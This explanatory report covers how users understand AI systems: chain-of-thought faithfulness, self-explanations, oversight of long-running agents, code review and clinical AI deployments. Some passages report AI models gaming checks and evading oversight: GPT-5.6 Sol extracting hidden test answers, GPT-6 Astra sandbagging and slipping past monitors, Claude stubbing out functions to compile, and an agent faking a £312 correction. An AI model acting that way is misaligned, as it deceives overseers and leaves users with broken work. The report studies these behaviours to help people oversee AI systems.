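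The proposal depends on a cooperative system. Kim and colleagues accept that inspection may suit high-stakes uses better, because a deceptive system could mislead the person it was teaching. Their examples are hypothetical. They also expect the method to be hard to evaluate, since the user's replies become part of it and no two conversations are alike. They recommend judging it by results, such as whether developers find faults faster. But they also value understanding itself, as a way for people to keep up with increasingly capable systems, and a test of speed or accuracy wouldn't measure that benefit.

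None of these studies measured whether people worked better with a system after learning about its internals. Lindsey and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues tested their findings on language models. Schut and colleagues tested grandmasters, but they solved the final puzzles alone. A direct test would randomly assign users to two groups. One group would get guidance drawn from the system's internals, and the other would get an equally short description, based on ordinary testing, of where the system fails. Researchers would then compare how well each group worked with the system. Without the second group, they couldn't tell whether a benefit came from knowledge of the internals or from a warning that a deployer could have written without studying them.

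## Can users rely on a language model's own account of its process?

Few users will see a language model's activations, but anyone can ask it to explain itself, and many models write a chain of thought before they answer. These accounts help a user form an accurate process model only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its answer. A plausible account is factually correct and makes sense, but it may still be unfaithful, as when Claude described how it adds.

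| Account | Faithful if | Merely plausible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | The answer depends on the written steps, and they leave out nothing important | The steps make sense, but something else settled the answer |
| Explanation written after the answer | It names the facts that produced the answer | It names facts that would justify the answer |
| Dialogue in which the user asks questions | The replies match what the model does when the user changes the case | The replies fit together, or fit the user's own theory, but not the model's behaviour |

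*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers, so age must have affected the result. An explanation that mentions only chest pain may be medically sound, but it is not faithful because it leaves out age.

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing them. They found that answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. Even when an answer depends on the chain of thought, the text can omit other influences on the answer.

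An explanation that a model gives after its answer can't have caused that answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and may mislead because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. In a dialogue, users have more chances to hint at the reply they expect.

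### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't check an explanation directly, because nobody knows what caused the answer. The hint test avoids this problem by adding a cause:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

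Suppose researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn. The model correctly answers C. The researchers then add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model answers B. The reasons given in its chain of thought are that Mars is much smaller than Jupiter and that small planets spin faster. This explanation is unfaithful because it omits the professor's opinion. A faithful explanation would include that the opinion changed the answer, though the answer would still be wrong.

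A user who believed the unfaithful explanation would conclude that the model was mistaken about planets and might try to correct it with facts about rotation. Removing the professor's opinion from the prompt would work better.

A single changed answer doesn't prove that the hint caused the change, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* therefore argues against judging faithfulness from single runs. Suppose the model picks B in 2 of 10 runs without the hint and in 9 of 10 with it. About two of those nine answers would probably have been B anyway, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may be accurate in those runs.

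### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, they added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These biases systematically changed models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

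Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The models received six types of hint, including a user's opinion and information they should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, which is a problem for users, who tend to trust longer explanations more. In another experiment, further training led models to exploit hints for reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

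Young gave the same types of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29 per cent of those given with a hint. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

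The exact figures depend on how acknowledgements are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is hard to explain by classification alone. So a user can't assume that what she has learned about one model's chain of thought applies to another's.

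Models acknowledged suggestions from the user only 53.9 per cent of the time, the second-lowest rate among the six types of hint. This is probably the most common hint in ordinary use, because people often include their own opinion when they ask a question. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short. In either case, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

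A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences or misstate how much the hint mattered, so the test is narrow. Mayne and colleagues add that the test becomes less informative as models improve, because hints sway them less often.

A model's activations can reveal a hint's influence even when its chain of thought doesn't. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Before the model had written any of its chain of thought, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as another language model that read the whole chain. Probes that read the activations after the chain was written were more accurate. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a technique similar to the Jacobian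 lens at each word of a chain of thought and train a classifier on the results to find where the chain becomes unfaithful.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also read chains of thought, or have other models read them, to catch misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a chain of thought allows this. It is less demanding than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can omit much of the process and still reveal a bad plan.

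OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The overview concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

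OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the decline also appears on OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to passages from the system card, Astra's detailed technical report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. These evaluations concern misbehaviour, so they don't show whether Astra explains ordinary answers less faithfully than Sol did.

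Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

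Developers' published rules go beyond monitorability. Under the constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026, Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning. What it writes before an answer may be exploratory but should reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. Such a document describes the developer's aim, and the hint tests measure how far models fall short of it. A rule against lying also can't make an account faithful if the model has no access to the process it describes.

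### Does an explanation help people predict the next answer?

An account that isn't fully faithful may still help a user predict what the model will do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT, a sandwich that contains bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. This explanation was correct about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca too. When asked, GPT-4 said it was not.

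For each explanation, language models wrote related questions, and people judged which answer the explanation implied. The researchers dropped questions to which it implied no answer, then measured its precision:

precision = related questions where the model gave the implied answer / related questions with an implied answer

Precision was about 80 per cent on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Chains of thought were not substantially more precise than explanations written after the answer. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation, so training a model to give explanations that people approve of may not improve precision.

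The 80 per cent figure doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because people might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne and colleagues therefore compared predictions made without and with the explanation, as Hase and Bansal had, and calculated what share of the possible improvement it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it adds 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30 per cent.

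Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in each pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

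This is the best evidence that self-explanations carry information about a model's behaviour, but five other language models made the predictions. People seem to benefit less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

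That rise in confidence is more worrying, although answering the same question a second time may account for some of it. Results from language models are a poor substitute for tests on people. Language models that made the same kind of prediction gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong model and 30 for a weak one. On questions that both answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time.

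Participants' written comments suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the altered question. Participants did badly when a persuasive detail in the explanation had no bearing on the new answer. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would judge police officers.

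### Why an incomplete account can still help

Suppose a language model diagnoses heart disease in every patient who has chest pain during exercise or is over 70. It attributes one diagnosis to the patient's chest pain and doesn't mention age. Among 100 similar patients, 40 have the pain, 10 are over 70 without it, and the other 50 have no such pain and aren't over 70. The model diagnoses heart disease in 50 of the 100.

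Without an explanation, a doctor might expect the model to give everyone the same diagnosis, and she would be right about 50 of the 100 patients. If she follows the model's account and goes by chest pain, she will be right about 90. The account corrects 40 of her 50 errors even though it leaves out one of the model's two rules. However, she will still be wrong about all ten older patients without chest pain, and she will have no warning of this.

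Knowing a model's rule can also help users predict its behavior when the rule is a bad one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb", and no others. If the model accurately reports this rule, users know that it will refuse a harmless question about the history of bomb disposal and answer a dangerous one that avoids the word. But an account can be completely faithful and still be useless for prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that the numbers inside a model describe its process perfectly, but nobody can predict an answer by reading them.

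Although self-explanations help on average, some do harm. Mayne and colleagues found that 5 to 15 per cent of self-explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

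Explanations gave the smallest gain on moral dilemmas, 6.0 per cent, and the largest on diabetes, 42.8 per cent. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if a person's education or occupation changed, but not if their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations came mostly from models' difficulty describing how they used relevant facts, rather than from concealed social bias.

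### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps more than another sensible explanation would. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own process. If so, the advantage is small, and most of the benefit comes from information that another model could have supplied.

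Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Would this change your answer?*. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary use and investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining a program with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 runs, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the agent renamed the inputs to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs. The original names had caused the error, and a user could not have learned this by checking Gemma's arithmetic.

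The researchers then trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversations. In a further test, each of two small models learned from data about itself and from data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no privileged access. The two studies may not conflict, since Mayne and colleagues used more capable models and measured something different.

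Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Success on the hint test also does not guarantee success on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

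In this study, three tools that read the model's activations, including the natural-language autoencoder, gave predictors no advantage over reading the conversation alone. Their output usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

### Learning through dialogue

Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model adapts its explanations to the user, partly because anyone writing an explanation has to guess what the reader doesn't know. Without a mental model of the user, a language model can tell her what she needs only by luck or by saying too much, and she has to keep reminding it what she doesn't understand. Kim and colleagues also want the model to offer unrequested clarifications and suggest what to explore next.

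They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's principle that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but that they can do with guidance. They also worry that people without technical training will fall furthest behind as AI systems become more complex, and think conversation could make explanations accessible to them.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account and may miss important behaviour, because it covers only what comes up. They also note that the model's picture of the user can affect its answers in subtle and unwanted ways. They suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation for other people to check.

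Kim and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for deception. Researchers could question a model while altering its activations, then compare its replies with the changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it did not control. This is still only a proposal, and ordinary users could not do it.

Even cooperative models often can't explain why they succeed or fail. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but struggle to explain the grammar. They suggest that the user and the model could work out the reasons together, with the user posing hypothetical cases and the model reporting what it would do.

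Researchers could evaluate such a dialogue by asking the user to predict the model's behaviour on new cases. For example, after discussing the model's criteria for a good response, she could judge new responses and compare her verdicts with the model's. This kind of simulatability test is hard to run fairly because no two conversations are alike. Researchers could save money by replacing users with language models, but Hong and Roth's results suggest that the models would be an unreliable guide to what people learn.

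Users can already check some of what a model tells them in dialogue. For example, a programmer might ask Gemma whether it would still get the range wrong if she renamed the inputs. Its answer may be false, but she can test it by renaming them and running the prompt several times.

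## What must users understand about agents that work for hours unattended?

A user can check a language model's explanation of its own behavior by changing the prompt and running it again. This is much harder after an agent has worked overnight reading files, running programs and sending messages, because the result depends on hundreds of steps and the user can't undo all of them.

Suppose the treasurer of a charity asks an agent to match a year of bank payments to the donor records and email each donor a tax receipt. The next morning, the agent reports that the totals agree and that it has sent 412 receipts. Its report leaves out four things she needs to know to judge whether the work went well.

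| What she needs to know | What the agent did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Matched payments by surname and amount, then sent the receipts | Nobody looked at the matches before the emails went out |
| The permissions | Had access to the bank statements, the donor records and the charity's email | It could change records as well as read them |
| The assumptions | Treated every unlabelled payment as a donation | Some were rent for the charity's hall |
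| The success check | Compared the two totals | They agreed only because it had added a "correction" of £312 |

Her process model includes what the agent did in each case. She also needs her task model to see that the assumption was wrong, because only someone who knows the charity would know that a dance school rents the hall.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 300 steps has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 74 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is 5 per cent. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which improves these odds. But their errors aren't independent, since one bad early assumption can make every later step wrong.

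Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who were early users of tools that run several agents together. The developers thought of the agents as a team whose members had roles, such as assistant or reviewer. They also described errors that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops. Thinking of the agents as a team helps a user remember which agent does what, but it may lead her to expect a stuck agent to ask for help, as a colleague would. These developers also built such systems, so other users probably know less about what happens between the agents.

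In conversation, people discover misunderstandings from each other's replies. An agent working unattended gets no replies, so its assumptions are especially easy to miss. The treasurer had no chance to correct the agent until after the receipts had gone out. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, expect shared assumptions and goals to matter more as AI systems work for longer without waiting for a reply. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent made during a long task without telling the user, and whether it can point to evidence the user can check.

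### One set of test runs, three different scores

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into a problem like the treasurer's when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the system's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, not how long the agent runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

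METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a system exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

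| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the system's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The resulting figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

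Someone who knew only which runs had passed would have arrived at the highest figure, nearly seven working weeks. They might then give the system a seven-week project with no hidden answer to extract. METR avoided this mistake by looking at how the system had passed. It could read the raw chain of thought, which many users can't see and which can leave out what drove the behaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

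The rate of cheating in these tests is a poor guide to other work, since METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect it. But an agent can cheat wherever it can satisfy a check without doing the work. For example, the £312 correction made the treasurer's totals agree without explaining where the money had gone.

### What people miss when the checks pass

Users may accept work because it passed a check, even when they know the check is incomplete. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Two tasks had correct code, two had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a fault that the checks missed. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functions.

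Participants found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the rest, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that a good task model helped more than familiarity with agents. Everyone had been told that the checks were incomplete, which was accurate and relevant process knowledge, but most faults still got through. To act on it, participants had to understand the task well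 enough to work out which cases the checks might have left out.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference needs confirmation. If it holds up, it is a problem for supervising long tasks, because an agent may take many correct steps between mistakes.

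### Approving the plan before work starts

A user can catch some problems earlier by reviewing the agent's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 language model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

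The agent turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action. If a step says "buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars", a person would read it as complete, but the agent might carry out only one of the two transactions. The user has to split the step in two, and she will only do so if she knows that each step becomes one action. The researchers taught participants this rule beforehand.

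Taking part let people repair poor plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results. It did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent, possibly because they assumed a plausible plan would produce the right outcome. It also took a lot of mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks. Newer agents write better plans, so users have fewer errors to fix, but the remaining errors may be harder to see.

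Even a perfect plan describes only what the agent intends to do. The treasurer could have approved "match payments to donors" without knowing that some payments had no label, because that problem appeared only after the work began.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Software companies have the longest experience of checking agents' work at scale. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. (This is Hao He. Gaole He led the experiment on plans.)

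| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company met its goal, although not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

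We can combine these figures by setting the number of pull requests at the start to 100. By the end, there were 310. The number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number with no human review, except perhaps by the author, grew ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

Quality did not obviously fall with less review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the problems may not have appeared yet, since He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also measured review by counting comments, which doesn't show how well reviewers understood a change, because a reviewer may read every line and approve it without commenting.

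This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller effect across 224 organisations. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests written with AI than for others. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a minority of very productive people may account for most of it. Among contributors that the study calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

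Review is even lighter in some open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If knowing the code makes a contributor's own checks more reliable, these contributors should get more scrutiny than core members.

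### How one engineer checked a million lines

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026, he accepted over a million lines of AI-written code for it that he had not read in full, and he has explained in detail why. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The work took 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation itself took about two days, so most of the time went on making the code work.

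Several checks took the place of line-by-line understanding:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. Claude wrote the results up as a guide, which he read.
2. He tried the procedure on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.
3. Two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the code but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions were to find faults.
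4. The new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, on six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.
5. He monitored the output for most of the 11 days. When a mistake kept recurring, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. His task model was excellent because he had written the first version of Bun and knew that a good result was a program that behaved as the old one did. His process model mostly covered the procedure he had set up, rather than how Claude translated individual lines.

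That knowledge mattered when things went wrong. Told to get all the code to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. This got the code to compile without doing the work, much like the £312 correction. Sumner changed the instructions, and Claude stopped doing this within hours. Early on, some agents also ran commands that interfered with each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Some tests could exhaust the machine's memory, so he had the operating system limit how much they could use. Unlike a ban, which depends on the agent obeying it, that limit holds even if the user has misjudged what the agent will do.

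The tests did not catch every fault that the translation introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one, a line of code worked in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the public release, because Rust and Zig treat that kind of line differently. He also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his own copy.

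Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and a company is more likely to publicise a success than a failure. The job also suited this approach unusually well, because a translation can be compared with the original and Bun's tests existed before the agents started. The treasurer has no correct matches from an earlier year's agent to compare with the current agent's.

### What each safeguard costs in attention

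Bun's checks took a lot of one expert's time, even though he read only part of the code. Other users have less attention to give and must decide where it will help most.

| Safeguard | Mental model it supports | Cost in attention | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Process model (what the agent intends), and task model if it makes the user settle what she wants | Moderate, before the work starts | Problems that appear later |
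| Summary | Process model, as the agent describes it | Low | Choices that the agent doesn't report |
| Log of actions | Process model (what the agent did) | Very high if she reads all of it | The reasons for an action |
| Tests | Error boundary, for the cases tested. Writing them also exercises the task model | High to write, low to run | Cases that nobody thought to test |
| Smaller steps | Both, because each result is easier to compare with what she wanted | Spread over the whole job | Errors that show only when the parts come together |

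A summary is quick to read, but it adds little if it contains only a statement that the task succeeded. It would be more useful if it listed the agent's assumptions and linked each one to evidence. The treasurer could read "I treated 23 unlabelled payments as donations" in a few seconds, and she would probably think of the dance school at once. She can't rely on the list being complete, so she also needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

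A log provides that record, but hardly anyone will read hundreds of entries carefully, so it is more useful for searching. If the treasurer searches it for changes to donor records, which she never asked for, she will find the correction quickly. To know what to search for, she needs to know what the agent had permission to do.

Tests save the most attention when someone will use them many times, as with Bun. They protect against the user's fatigue but not gaps in her task model. She may also find it harder to write good tests if she has lost touch with the work. Keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them also helps, although the GPT-5.6 Sol case shows that hiding a test does not always keep its contents secret.

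Smaller steps make each result easier to understand. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who mostly gave agents small tasks, so they didn't have to watch the agent work and could review the result more easily afterwards. The study notes that its findings may not extend to longer and more complex tasks. Splitting a long job also removes part of the reason for using an agent, and when agents ask for approval often, users can start giving it out of habit. One regular user told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange with an agent could be mindless if the user's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a request to fix something.

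It therefore makes sense for the agent to pause where a mistake would be hard to reverse. The treasurer can let it match payments overnight in a copy of the records, without access to email. In the morning, she can check the unlabelled payments and anything the agent changed before allowing it to send the receipts.

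## How can a deployer check that users understand enough?

The charity treasurer learned that she had misunderstood her agent only after the receipts had gone out. A deployer can look for such misunderstandings before anyone relies on the system. One way to start is to ask future users what they want to know.

### What pathologists asked for

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance where the system was strong and weak, what its designers had optimised it for, and what medical point of view it reflected, such as whether it leaned towards harsher or milder grades. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

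The developers found many of these questions hard to answer, as the same group reports in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021). For example, pathologists wanted to know how the system handled crushed tissue, but nobody had recorded which images showed it, so the team had to label images again. Knowledge of the system's odd mistakes was scattered among the engineers. One such mistake was marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, which no pathologist would do.

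Accuracy figures alone did not help, because pathologists did not know how their own accuracy compared. The team found that the system was better than general pathologists at distinguishing grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. They turned this into a rule that pathologists who are unsure between the two should consider the system's answer carefully if it is group 1, because they may be grading too high. With this rule, pathologists can see how the system's error boundary compares with their own.

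Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the system over eight weeks and received a weekly summary of the training material. Afterwards, 17 of them described what they had found useful, and nine of those 17 mentioned the rule.

| Pathologists | Accuracy without the system | Accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule (9) | 71% | 78% |
| Did not mention it (8) | 69% | 72% |

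The difference between the groups' scores with the system was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and say that it can't establish causation. Conscientious people may have remembered the rule and also used the system more carefully in other ways. The groups scored similarly without the system, which is evidence against the first group simply being better pathologists. Someone can also know a rule without mentioning it. Still, a deployer can't assume that users remember what they were told, even with weekly reminders.

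### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

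*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied nurses in 11 clinics who used a system that screens for diabetic blindness. The designers had made the system reject photographs below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The rejections frustrated nurses, especially when they thought the image showed no disease, and some lost time retaking or editing images. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

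The nurses may have been wrong about the rejected images. Most felt able to judge whether disease was present but not how severe it was. One told Beede and colleagues, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." About half of patients with unusable images have significant eye disease, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*. But the image readers in that study also disagreed about quality, rejecting from 3 to 27 per cent of images.

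The researchers changed the procedure. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside patients' records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. Teaching the nurses more about the quality rule would not have improved the light or shortened a patient's journey. Part of what had been missing was the developers' knowledge of how conditions in the clinics would affect the images.

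Tests of accuracy alone would have missed how often a diabetic retinopathy screening system used in Thailand rejected images. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a trial of the system with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites from December 2018 to March 2020. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked its work. But it rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

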